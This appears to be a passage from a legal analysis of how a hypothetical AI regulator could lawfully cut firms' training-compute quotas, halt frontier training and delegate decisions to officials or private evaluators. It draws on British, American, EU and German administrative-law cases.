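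The exceptions cover some very expensive changes. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered operators of American reactors to prepare to keep their fuel cool during a long loss of power. It treated the measure as part of adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. Under the rule, the NRC must still explain in writing why it is using an exception, although in an emergency it may do so afterwards.

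To change a single licence, the NRC issues a modification order stating the violation or hazard. The operator normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. The NRC can make the order effective immediately for safety reasons, but the operator can then ask the hearing judges to suspend it on the ground that it rests on mere suspicion. New hearing rules apply to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, but their timetables do not cover enforcement cases, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

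In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. One aim is to set stringent thresholds for when the NRC can demand design changes after construction has begun, according to *The First Step Has Been Taken*, a newsletter post by mestes (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

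| Regime | Time for the holder | What the regulator must show | Faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licences in general | Notice and a chance to comply, with no fixed period | Facts or conduct that justify withdrawal | Wilful breach, or public health, interest or safety |
| US broadcasting | At least 30 days to protest | The change serves the public interest | Shorter notice where life or property is at risk |
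| US reactors | Normally 20 days to answer an order | Substantial safety gain that justifies the cost | Compliance or adequate protection |
| British energy | At least 28 days to comment, then normally 56 days | Reasons that can survive an appeal | Very narrow |

A test like the NRC's would make Order 3 much harder to justify. The smaller quota would stop the firm training any model above 10^27 operations, which the regulator could present as a safety gain. But it would also leave less compute for retraining smaller models to remove faults. The regulator would have to compare these effects and explain why the net gain was worth leaving most of the firm's chips idle.

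### Changes that reach into the past

A retroactive change gives past conduct a legal consequence it did not have at the time. The leading American case on retroactive rules is *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the US health department changed how it calculated hospitals' wage costs under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A court struck down the rule because the department had not taken public comments. The department reissued it in 1984 with effect from 1981, and tried to recover about $2 million from seven hospitals. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this because Congress had not clearly authorised it.

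Justice Scalia agreed, but pointed out that many lawful rules change the value of things people did in the past. If the government raises the tax on future income from trusts, a trust set up last year becomes less valuable, but the new rate applies only to income not yet received. He thought a court should strike down such a rule only if it was unreasonable. German constitutional law makes nearly the same distinction. Parliament may hardly ever change the consequences of events that are over, but it can usually change the future consequences of a situation that is still going on, if it takes proper account of the people who relied on the old law.

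*Bowen* concerns general rules, and Order 3 is an individual order. *Chenery II* gives agencies more room to act retroactively when they decide individual cases, but that wouldn't help the AI regulator much, because section 3 of the example Act expressly allowed the firm to do this training.

Neither the US Constitution nor the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to impose criminal penalties for an act that was lawful when it was committed.

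### Promises and settled practice

A regulator sometimes tells firms that it will not change the rules. In Britain and the EU, a firm that relied on such a statement may claim a legitimate expectation. Under this doctrine, a court will hold an authority to a promise or settled practice unless the authority has a good enough reason to depart from it.

The British test requires a promise that was clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification, as its recipients would reasonably have understood it. If there was one, the authority must show that breaking it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate public aim. EU law requires "precise assurances", and a business can't complain about a change that a prudent trader would have foreseen.

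Claimants occasionally win. In Trinidad, about 2,000 minibus-taxi owners moved to a new terminal after the government assured them that their state-owned competitor would not control them there. The government later put the competitor in charge and made the owners buy permits from it. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ruled for the owners in *Paponette* (2010) because the government had not explained why it broke its promise.

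American courts check whether an agency considered people's expectations, but do not enforce them in this way. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must give good reasons, and more detailed ones if people had relied heavily on the old policy. In 2020 the Court set aside a decision to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered how they had planned their lives around that protection, but the agency remained free to try again with better reasons.

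The firm facing Order 3 would get little help from the example Act itself. Section 3 gives it a quota, but section 4 lets the regulator vary that quota, and this kind of qualification defeats a claim. The firm would need something more specific, such as a letter from the regulator promising not to change the quota until the firm's new data centre had paid for itself.

### Fish that nobody caught

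The nearest real dispute over a cut like Order 3 was *United Kingdom Association of Fish Producer Organisations v Secretary of State* (2013), in which Mr Justice Cranston had to decide whether a minister could move quota from one part of the English fishing fleet to another.

The EU gave Britain a yearly quota for each stock of fish, such as plaice in a particular sea area. From 1999 the government divided each quota mainly by fixed units, based on what each boat had landed between 1994 and 1996. Owners of larger boats traded these units, borrowed against them and paid capital gains tax on them. Most of these owners belonged to producer organisations, which managed the quota for their members. Smaller boats, under 10 metres, shared a separate pool that was often too small.

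In February 2012 the environment department announced that it would permanently move some quota units to the smaller boats without compensation. It considered only quota that the holders had not caught, swapped or leased. For each stock, officials found the year between 2007 and 2010 in which the holders had left the least quota unused, and took 80 per cent of that year's unused amount. They also checked that the small boats were likely to catch the fish. Their first list came to 10,494 units. After nine appeals to the minister, it fell to 7,901, or 0.4 per cent of the units that English producer organisations held.

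The organisations made three claims in court, and Cranston rejected all of them:

- **Legitimate expectation.** Officials had said since 1998 that nobody would lose units by leaving fish uncaught, and a minister told MPs in 2007 that "The quota is not ours to take back". Cranston found no unqualified promise. The published rules left allocation to ministers' discretion and reserved a right to depart from them, and he thought the 2007 remark looked unscripted.
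- **Property.** Holders said the minister had taken a valuable asset, which one valuer put at £1,405,000. Cranston agreed that the units were possessions under human rights law, but found that the minister had not interfered with them, because quota nobody had wanted to use for four years had no market value.
- **Discrimination.** Only English organisations lost units, although some boats elsewhere in the UK would benefit. Cranston accepted this as a practical result of devolution, which gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland their own fisheries administrations.

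The organisations also argued that the cut was retrospective, since it penalised them for unused quota in years when they had no reason to fish just to keep it. Cranston answered that the minister had not reopened any past transaction. He also accepted that basing the cut on past years prevented holders from catching fish just to protect their units. This is a little hard on an owner who left quota uncaught in 2008 because officials had told him it was safe, but such an owner had lost very little. Six days after the judgment, the minister told the Commons that the transfer would go ahead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th July 2013* (2013).

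The case gives an AI regulator some support, especially the judge's view that a public authority can usually change its policy on a scarce resource. But the firm in Order 3 is in a much better position than the fishermen because it is using its quota. It has already trained three times as much as the new figure allows, so Cranston's main reason for finding no real loss does not apply to it.

### Whether a quota is property

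Cranston's ruling may have strengthened later claims even though the holders lost. Appleby and Pieraccini, in *Fishing quota*, wrote that his reasoning on human rights had potentially established quota as a possession. Cranston relied on a test from earlier English cases, which depends on whether a permission has a monetary value and its holder can market it. The fishing units met this test because people bought and sold them, even though he thought the trade was "built very much of sand".

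The example Act does not let firms sell their quotas, so an English judge might well decide that a training quota is not a possession. The firm could argue instead that the cut damages its business as a whole. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of that argument from a Swedish restaurant that had lost its alcohol licence, but ruled against the restaurant because the state had good enough reasons. The same would probably happen to a firm whose quota the regulator cut after a serious accident.

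In the United States the claim would be weaker still. The government must pay compensation when it takes private property, but in *Conti v. United States* (2002) a federal appeals court held that a permit to catch swordfish was not property, mainly because the holder couldn't sell it or keep others out and the government could revoke it. Congress often settles the question by statute. Under the refrigerant law, for example, an allowance is not a property right, even though firms can trade allowances. The chips are the firm's property, but Order 3 leaves the firm free to sell them, rent them out or use them to run finished models, so a court would probably not find that the government had taken them.

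A drafter who wants quotas to be easy to change should therefore state that they are not property and be cautious about letting firms trade them. Trading would help chips and quotas reach the firms that value them most, but each buyer would have paid for a quota of a particular size, which the regulator might later change.

### Who hears the appeal

How much a right of appeal helps a firm depends on what the appeal body can do. An American court reviewing Order 3 would ask whether the regulator acted within the statute, considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision. If not, the court would normally send the decision back to the regulator and would rarely set a quota itself.

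British energy companies can appeal against a licence change to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which employs economists and has time to examine a regulator's figures. A licence holder or a consumer body has 20 working days from the decision to ask for permission to appeal. The CMA can allow the appeal if the regulator got a fact or the law wrong, gave a relevant duty too little weight, or made a change that will not achieve its stated effect. It generally has four months to decide, or six for price controls, and the change can take effect in the meantime unless the CMA suspends it. In 2021 gas and electricity network companies appealed against Ofgem's limits on their profits. They failed to overturn the basic rate of return, but the CMA removed a deduction that Ofgem had made because it expected the companies to beat their targets.

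That system depends on a body that understands the industry and does not answer to the regulator. An AI regulator might employ most of the government's experts on frontier training, leaving few others to hear an appeal. In the fishing case, nine appeals to the decision-maker reduced the transfer by about a quarter before anyone went to court, which suggests that even this kind of appeal is worth having.

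### Order 3 in figures

Suppose the quota runs from January to December and the cut takes effect on 1 July, when the firm has used 3 x 10^27 operations. The firm had 2 x 10^27 left under the old quota and is now 2 x 10^27 over the new one. Its total includes 4 x 10^26 for a training run that began on 1 April, which is about three months' work for 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. The run needs 6 x 10^26 to finish.

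Order 3 only gives the new figure, so a court could read it in at least three ways.

| How the new quota applies | Left for July to December | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole year, as if it had always been 10^27 | Nothing | The firm has already broken the law |
| To the whole year, but only later training can be a breach | Nothing | All training stops, including the current run |
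| Only to the rest of the year, in proportion | 5 x 10^26 | The run can finish, with 3 x 10^26 to spare |

The first reading is fully retroactive, because the Act allowed the firm to use 5 x 10^27 operations when it did the training. It should fail in every system described here.

The second is more plausible, because it limits only what the firm does next and doesn't punish past training. But it leaves the firm with a quota of zero for six months, so the regulator has imposed Order 5 on one company. The regulator would face the same objection that "vary" does not cover a shutdown, and would have to explain why it was reasonable to waste a run that was two-thirds complete. If it wanted to stop the firm training, it should have given reasons for that.

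A court would probably prefer the third reading, or send the order back to the regulator to make its meaning clear. A better Act would settle the matter in advance with a transition clause along these lines:

1. A cut in a licensee's quota takes effect no earlier than 56 days after the regulator publishes its decision, and the regulator must first allow 28 days for a response.
2. Training before the cut takes effect is not a breach of the new quota.
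3. For the rest of that year, the licensee may use the new quota in proportion to the days remaining.
4. The licensee may finish a run that it declared to the regulator before receiving notice of the proposed cut, up to the declared size, even if this exceeds the quota.
5. The regulator deducts any other training between the notice and the cut from the licensee's quota for the following year.
6. The regulator may shorten these periods or stop a run if it finds in writing that waiting would endanger life. It must hear the licensee within 14 days of doing so.

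The run in this example fits within the half-year allowance, so the fourth rule doesn't affect it, but the rule would let a run that still needed 9 x 10^26 operations finish. The sixth rule is necessary because the run itself may be dangerous, and a right to finish it would then defeat the purpose of the order.

Long notice gives a firm time to train heavily under its old quota. To cut the quota on 1 July, the regulator would have to give notice by 8 April. In those 84 days, a firm training at a steady pace would use about 1.4 x 10^27 operations, more than the new quota allows for a whole year, and a firm that expected to lose its appeal would train faster. Under the fifth rule, the regulator would therefore deduct any training since the notice, except the declared run, from the firm's quota for the following year. There is a precedent in EU fisheries law, under which the Commission could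 deduct overfished amounts from a country's later quotas, and did so to Ireland's mackerel quota for 2007 to 2012. Here the declared run accounts for nearly 4 x 10^26 operations, so the regulator would deduct about 10^27 and leave the firm with almost nothing for the following year.

The firm would object that this gives a proposal the force of a decision. But it would have known the consequence before it trained, and it would lose nothing if the regulator dropped the proposal. Capping the deduction at half of the next year's quota would make the rule easier to defend as proportionate, but would give the firm less reason to slow down.

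## Which official may make the order

Section 4 of the example Act gives the variation power to "the regulator", an organisation, so a person has to decide and sign for it. Suppose the regulator has a board of seven, a chief executive whom the board appoints, and staff organised in teams. In the American version, the President appoints the board members with the Senate's consent. If a licensed model causes deaths on a Friday evening, the chief executive may want to sign Order 5 that night rather than wait for Tuesday's board meeting. A firm could then argue that the wrong person had stopped its training, even if the Act clearly allowed a six-month halt.

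### A presumption about the statute

Some lawyers apply the maxim against delegating a delegated power to Congress itself, but it more often applies to a body that receives a power from the legislature. In that setting, lawyers usually quote it as *delegatus non potest delegare*. A legislature that gives a power to a particular body has presumably chosen that body for its expertise, membership or accountability, and the choice would mean little if the body could pass the power to anyone it liked.

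In a 1943 article named after the maxim, the law professor John Willis argued that it is only a starting point for reading a statute. It can be displaced by the wording of the Act, the kind of power, the number of decisions or the character of the body. Courts have broadly agreed. Because the maxim is a presumption and not a constitutional rule, the legislature can let almost anyone sign the order, subject to separate limits in the constitution. Section 5 of the example Act relies on this when it lets the regulator authorise "any person" to exercise its functions.

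### When an official's decision counts as the minister's

British courts relaxed the presumption for ministers in *Carltona* (1943), in which a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. The power belonged to the Commissioners of Works, headed by a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry had made the decision. Lord Greene held that ministers' functions were so "multifarious" that no minister could attend to them all personally. Officials normally exercise them under the minister's authority, and the minister is responsible for what they do.

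In such a case, the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister has therefore not, strictly speaking, delegated the power, and the official needs no written authorisation.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) shows a limit on who may make an order for a minister. In July 1973 the British authorities detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial as a suspected terrorist. He was sentenced to a total of four and a half years in prison for two escape attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 opinion by a government lawyer, who thought a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each detention personally. A junior minister had signed Adams's order, and there was no evidence that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had considered it.

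The legislation let the Secretary of State order a detention "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that somebody was involved in terrorism. A separate paragraph let either the Secretary of State or a junior minister sign the order. Lord Kerr, for all five judges, held that Whitelaw had to decide for himself, and quashed the convictions. He gave these reasons:

- The drafters had dealt with making and signing an order separately, which would have been pointless if a junior minister could do both.
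- The junior minister was signing an order "of the Secretary of State", which suggested that somebody else had made it.
- The power was momentous, because it allowed detention without trial for a potentially unlimited time.
- One person could do the work. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every order himself.

Kerr contrasted this with an earlier case, in which the court had allowed junior ministers to share the Home Secretary's work of considering minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences. There were 274 of these to consider in 1990. He also doubted, without deciding the point, that judges should presume that officials may act for a minister. He thought, provisionally, that judges should look at the structure of the Act, its wording and the seriousness of the power.

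Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a commentary by barristers, suggests that the government may have to rethink its general assumption that officials can act for ministers. That seems too pessimistic, because few statutes separate making an order from signing it. Still, the government tried to reverse the ruling. In a statement on *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, Hilary Benn, the Northern Ireland Secretary, called the court's interpretation erroneous and argued that Whitelaw would have made the same decision on the same papers (Benn, 2025). Benn also said that the detention was unlawful because Whitelaw had not personally signed the order, which is not quite right. A junior minister was allowed to sign, but Whitelaw had to consider the case himself and had not. An AI regulator facing a similar challenge would therefore need minutes showing that the right people had discussed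 the order.

Retaking the decision could not help in Adams's case, decades after the detention. Parliament instead tried to validate the old orders retrospectively. Section 46 of the UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023* treated authorised ministers as having always been able to exercise the power. Hansard's *Interim Custody Orders* (2025) records Benn later telling the Commons that the Northern Ireland courts had found this validation unlawful too. The government put a new version into the bill he was describing, which was still before Parliament in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach calls for ‘continued progress’ on NI legacy law after UK government* (2026).

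### Boards and their staff

The *Carltona* principle does not easily apply to a regulator's board. It depends on a minister who answers to Parliament for the whole department, whereas board members usually have no seat in Parliament. Legislatures also tend to choose a board for its mix of members, which no single employee can reproduce.

Under Britain's national scheme for dock work, local boards made up equally of employers' and workers' representatives could discipline dockers. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager, not the local board, had suspended dockers in a dispute over unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were void and that the board could not validate them by approving them afterwards, because a body cannot authorise in retrospect a decision it had no power to authorise in advance.

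In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), a local board had left a docker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was unlawful. Lord Somervell said that whether a duty can be delegated depends on the nature of the duty and the character of the person who holds it. Discipline was close to a judge's work, and the scheme had given it to a balanced board.

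Judges have been more flexible where a single office-holder plainly could not do everything. In *DPP v Haw* (2007) the High Court held that the head of London's police could let a superintendent set conditions for a protest outside Parliament, because the statute had given the power to an office whose responsibilities made delegation inevitable.

An AI regulator's staff could therefore probably handle routine licence conditions without express permission, because a part-time board could not write them all. Order 3, which cuts one firm's quota after an accident, looks more like the dockers' cases. Order 5 affects a whole industry, and such decisions are rare, so the board could hardly claim to be too busy to make it.

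### The American presumption

American courts start from nearly the opposite position when the power passes to someone who works for the agency. The leading statement is in *US Telecom v. FCC* (D.C. Circuit, 2004). Federal law required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and required the FCC to determine which parts, based partly on whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC found impairment nationwide for the switches serving households and small businesses, but let state commissions make exceptions. A company unhappy with a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling but was not guaranteed one.

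The FCC argued that it could delegate its power to an outside body because Congress had not forbidden it. The court held that an agency is presumed able to delegate to its subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but needs positive evidence of authority to delegate to outsiders, even another government body. The agency remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, so voters still know whom to blame. When outsiders decide, it is less clear who is accountable, and they may have their own aims.

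Before that ruling, some decisions appeared to forbid passing power to state commissions, while others appeared to allow it. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls that the law was a confusing mess when he was a new law clerk, and credits Judge Williams's opinion with putting it in order.

The presumption gives way when Congress names particular officials. A 1968 law let the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, authorise applications for wiretaps. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved an application, and the Supreme Court held that the evidence must be suppressed. As in *Adams*, the legislature had specified which senior officials could use an intrusive power. Section 4 of the example Act names only "the regulator", so an American court would probably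 let the chief executive act for the board.

### Officers of the United States

The Constitution limits which American officials may take important decisions, and an agency cannot avoid that limit by relying on the presumption that it may delegate to subordinates. Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints principal officers, such as heads of departments, with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President, the courts or a department head appoint inferior officers, who work under supervision. Employees can be hired in other ways, but they may not hold continuing posts with significant federal authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for a man penalised by an SEC administrative law judge because staff, rather than the commissioners, had appointed the judge.

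In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the powers of patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary, who could cancel a patent without review by any superior in the executive branch. It held by five votes to four that inferior officers could not have that much power. The Court kept the patent judges but let the director of the patent office review their decisions. Arthrex could therefore seek the director's review, but the ruling did not restore its patent.

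The Court applied the same reasoning to a health panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). The panel of volunteer experts recommends preventive treatments, and insurers must cover those it rates highly at no charge to patients. The challengers argued that its members had too much power to be appointed by the Health Secretary. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the Secretary can dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. The majority thought that the statute's description of the panel as "independent" did not protect its members from dismissal.

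The chief executive of the AI regulator could therefore sign Order 5 if the board had appointed her, could dismiss her and could review her decision. A board can count as a department head when it appoints officers, as the SEC's commissioners do. If the Act made her decision final, a licensee could cite *Arthrex* to challenge the order. A team leader hired by the personnel office should not sign it, because the power to stop an industry's AI training is significant authority on any reading of that term.

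### Passing on a power in Germany

Article 80(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, limits who may receive a power to make regulations. The recipient may pass the power on only if the Act granting it allows this, and only by making a regulation. The financial regulator, BaFin, makes some of its rules under powers transferred this way. Several Acts empower the finance ministry to make regulations and allow it to transfer that power, and the ministry has done so through a regulation listing the powers BaFin may use.

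A minister who wanted the AI regulator's board to make Order 5 would therefore have to authorise it by regulation rather than by letter. A regulation takes longer, but licensees can read it and see exactly who may stop their training.

### Signing somebody else's decision

The opposite fault occurs when the right official signs but another person decides. British lawyers call this acting under dictation. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister decided planning appeals, but his policy was to refuse permission for such digging unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court quashed his refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the appeal. The housing minister could give the objection great weight, but he had to make up his own mind.

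The Premier of Quebec, Maurice Duplessis, told the head of the province's liquor commission to cancel a Montreal restaurant's licence because the owner, Frank Roncarelli, had been paying bail for arrested Jehovah's Witnesses. The statute gave the decision to the commission. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay about $33,000 in damages personally.

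Consulting other people is lawful and often wise, so a challenger needs evidence that the board did not decide for itself. A record of a phone call from a minister would not prove this. The case would be stronger if the board had rejected a halt on Monday, received the call on Tuesday and ordered a halt on Wednesday without new evidence. In the telephone case, the D.C. Circuit similarly said that an agency may take advice from outsiders but may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions.

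Parliament can also make it lawful for a minister to dictate a regulator's decision by giving the minister a power to direct the regulator. The Online Safety Act lets a minister direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for reasons such as national security. Under such a power, the instruction is at least in writing and in the minister's own name.

### A regulator the President can dismiss

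A President can now put much more pressure on an American board. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the restriction in 1935.

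Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules and decides cases against firms, so the President must be able to dismiss its leaders. The AI regulator would do both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court left other functions for later cases and, on the same day, upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI agency would have no such history.

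The ruling removes most of Justice Kavanaugh's reason for wanting a stricter nondelegation test for independent agencies, since voters can now blame the President for what these agencies do. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if they had not been independent. But when the Court strikes down officials' protection from being fired, it usually leaves the agency's powers in place, so the President gains control of them.

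*Slaughter* decided whom the President may dismiss, not whether he may sign Order 5 himself when Congress has given the power to a board. If he instructs the board instead, members who refuse can lose their jobs, and an American court is unlikely to quash the order merely because the White House asked for it. The board would still need a reason that the Act recognises. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation was contrived.

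Congress can still make a board harder for a President to control. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which set how many members must take part, and supermajority votes. If the AI regulator needed five of its seven members to act, a President who dismissed three opponents of a halt could not get Order 5 until the Senate had confirmed a replacement. The same rule could also prevent a halt after a real accident. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a labour board reduced to two members had lacked power to decide cases. Those two members had already decided nearly 600. A single head, such as the Under Secretary for AI Security proposed in the FRONTIER Act bill, avoids that risk but is easier for a President to control.

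European law sometimes requires regulators to have the independence that *Slaughter* forbids. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany, partly because the German government could impose binding rules on the energy regulator in matters that EU directives left to the regulator.

### Order 5 with four signatures

Suppose that the Act expressly allows a six-month halt but does not contain section 5.

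| Who decides | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Valid if it has a quorum | Valid if it has a quorum |
| The chief executive | Probably void | Probably valid if the board appointed her and can review the order |
| A team leader | Void | Probably void under the Appointments Clause |
| The board, on the instruction of a minister or the President | Void unless the Act allows such directions | Probably valid if the board can justify it under the Act |

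If the chief executive signs an order on Friday that only the board may make, a British board could not make it valid by approving it on Tuesday, under *Barnard*. The board could, however, issue its own order from Tuesday. A firm that kept training over the weekend would not have broken the law. American courts are more willing to let the proper official ratify a defective decision, provided that official actually considers it.

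In Germany even the board's order would be void without a ministerial regulation transferring the power. A minister's instruction would be less of a problem there, because ministries supervise many agencies closely. The finance ministry, for example, oversees the legality and substance of BaFin's work.

### What section 5 adds

Section 5 helps the regulator most in Britain, where it displaces the presumption against sub-delegation. The chief executive could sign Order 5 if the board had already given her an authorisation that covered a halt. The board would keep its own power and could still overrule her.

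It is less clear whether she could then authorise a team leader. Section 5 lets "the regulator" authorise people to exercise "its functions", and authorising people is arguably one of those functions. On that reading, the power could pass down a chain without the board knowing who held it. A British court would probably resist this, especially since Order 5 changes a figure in an Act. Judges already take a narrow view of a minister's power to amend an Act, and section 5 would extend that power to "any person".

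In the United States, section 5 adds little when the regulator delegates to its own staff, which it could presumably do anyway. The section matters more for delegation to outsiders, such as the evaluator in Order 4, but it cannot override the Appointments Clause in either case. In Germany, it would be invalid because it allows the power to be transferred to anyone, and without a regulation.

The words "any person" also include the minister. A board under pressure could authorise the minister to vary quotas, and the minister could then openly order a halt without the board's agreement. A drafter who wants an independent regulator should limit section 5 to the regulator's own members and staff, and reserve industry-wide halts for the board. For a Friday night emergency, the Act could let the chief executive order a halt that lapses after 72 hours unless the board votes to continue it.

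## Giving decisions to evaluators, agencies and international bodies

Order 4 forbids licensees to deploy a model without a certificate from a named private evaluator. If the evaluator refuses, nobody at the regulator can authorise deployment. This delegation is harder to justify than letting a chief executive sign for her board, because an evaluator has its own clients and income, and voters cannot remove the people who run it.

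Regulators can hardly do without outside experts, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for private companies and institutes. Courts let a regulator take as much outside advice as it likes, but they object if it cannot reject the advice or if anything takes legal effect before it has decided.

### Two cinema licences

The Cinematograph Act 1909 let English county councils license cinemas and attach conditions. Parliament was mainly worried about fire, but councils soon used the conditions to control what people watched. They could not view every film themselves, but the film trade had set up a private body, the British Board of Film Censors, that viewed them.

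In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a cinema licence from Middlesex County Council forbade showing any film that the British Board of Film Censors had not certified. The licence holder showed one anyway, and the High Court held that he had committed no offence because the condition was void. Parliament had given the decision to the council, which had handed it to a private body and kept no power to disagree.

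London County Council used nearly the same condition but allowed uncertified films with its "express consent". In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), a defendant who had admitted children to a film the board had not passed for them relied on the Middlesex case. He lost because the council could still overrule the board, and so had not delegated the decision to it.

Lord Denning stated the rule in a 1976 case about London's film censorship. A council may treat the censorship board as an adviser whose views it accepts or rejects, as long as the council makes the final decision. Several councils banned *Monty Python's Life of Brian* in 1979 after the board had passed it.

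Order 4 has the same defect as the Middlesex licence, and adding the words "without the regulator's consent" would cure it. In its defence, the regulator could also point to section 5 of the example Act, which had no equivalent in the 1909 Act. A British court would probably accept a formal authorisation that let the evaluator approve deployments, but Order 4 as written is not one, because it only tells licensees what they must obtain.

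If an evaluator accepted such an authorisation, a licensee could challenge its refusals in court much as it could challenge the regulator's. In *Datafin* (1987) the Court of Appeal held that a private panel supervising company takeovers was open to judicial review because it performed a public function.

### Coal producers and telephone charges

The leading American case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers, by agreement with the miners' representatives, set maximum hours and minimum wages that bound the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down and called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they governed.

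Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940) the Court called this "unquestionably valid".

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) applied the distinction to the private company that helps run the FCC's subsidy fund. Every quarter the process goes like this:

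1. Carriers report the revenue they expect, and the company adds up the figures.
2. The company estimates what the subsidy programmes will cost under the FCC's rules.
3. It sends the FCC the cost estimate at least 60 days before the quarter starts, and the revenue total at least 30 days before.
4. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if necessary, and publishes the percentage that carriers must pay.
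5. The FCC has 14 more days to change the percentage before it is "deemed approved".

The challengers pointed to the words "deemed approved", which seemed to let the company's figures become law if the FCC did nothing. Justice Kagan answered that the FCC has already checked the figures and set the percentage before the 14 days begin, and that this period only gives it a last chance to reconsider.

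They also complained that the FCC nearly always accepts what the company sends. Kagan thought this did not matter as long as a private recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the company may discuss its figures with officials beforehand, or its task may be so narrow that there is little to dispute.

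The constitutional rule is lenient towards regulators. An AI regulator with three engineers could approve every evaluator's report within an hour of receiving it and still comply. The ordinary duty to give reasons would pose a greater legal risk, because a court would ask whether officials had really considered the evidence.

The FCC also controls the company more tightly than most regulators would control an evaluator. It appoints the company's directors and approves its budget. The company must ask the FCC for guidance if a rule is unclear, and anyone who objects to one of its decisions can have the FCC review it afresh. Estimating the cost of a subsidy is also a smaller job than judging whether a model is safe to release. Kagan's statement of the rule does not depend on the size of the job, but a judge who distrusted Order 4 would mention the difference.

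The case contains doubts from both directions. Justice Jackson joined the majority but questioned whether the Constitution contains any separate rule against private delegation, since its text does not mention one. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, never reached the issue. He would have struck the charge down because Congress gave the FCC too much power, and he listed three questions about the company that the challengers had not pressed:

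- **Authority.** Congress never expressly let the FCC give work to a private corporation. Section 5 of the example Act would answer this for the AI regulator.
- **Self-interest.** Most of the directors represent the carriers that the fund pays or the schools, hospitals and other groups that benefit from it, which might violate due process. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held on that ground that Amtrak, the passenger railway, could not help regulate the freight railways whose tracks it uses. A licensee could argue the same if a rival developer had a stake in the evaluator.
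- **Appointment.** The company's leaders might count as officers under the Appointments Clause. The objection is stronger against an evaluator with a veto than against one that only reports.

The Supreme Court also rejected a theory that would have helped a company challenging the example Act. The appeals court had held that a wide power for an agency and a large role for a private body could be unconstitutional together, even if neither was alone. Kagan replied that one rule guards against agencies legislating and the other against private bodies governing, so nearly breaking both is not a violation. A company must therefore succeed against either section 4 or Order 4 taken alone.

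### An agency must be able to change the proposal

A dispute about horse racing shows how much control an agency needs when outsiders write the rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate doping and safety at racetracks. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve the authority's rules if they were consistent with the Act, but could not replace a rule because it thought another would be better. A federal appeals court in the South, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2022 that this left the private body in charge. Congress responded within weeks by letting the commission "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended rulemaking scheme in 2023. (Litigation over the authority's enforcement powers continued.)

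The AI regulator's officials must be able to disagree with the evaluator's result, so it would not be enough for them to check that the evaluator had followed its own procedures.

The regulator's best American argument for Order 4 comes from the telephone case in which the D.C. Circuit stopped the FCC from passing decisions to state commissions. The court accepted that outsiders may gather facts and give advice, and that an agency may make their approval a reasonable condition of its own permission. For example, federal officials gave permits to drive on a protected stretch of coast on Fire Island, near New York, only to people who already held one from the local town.

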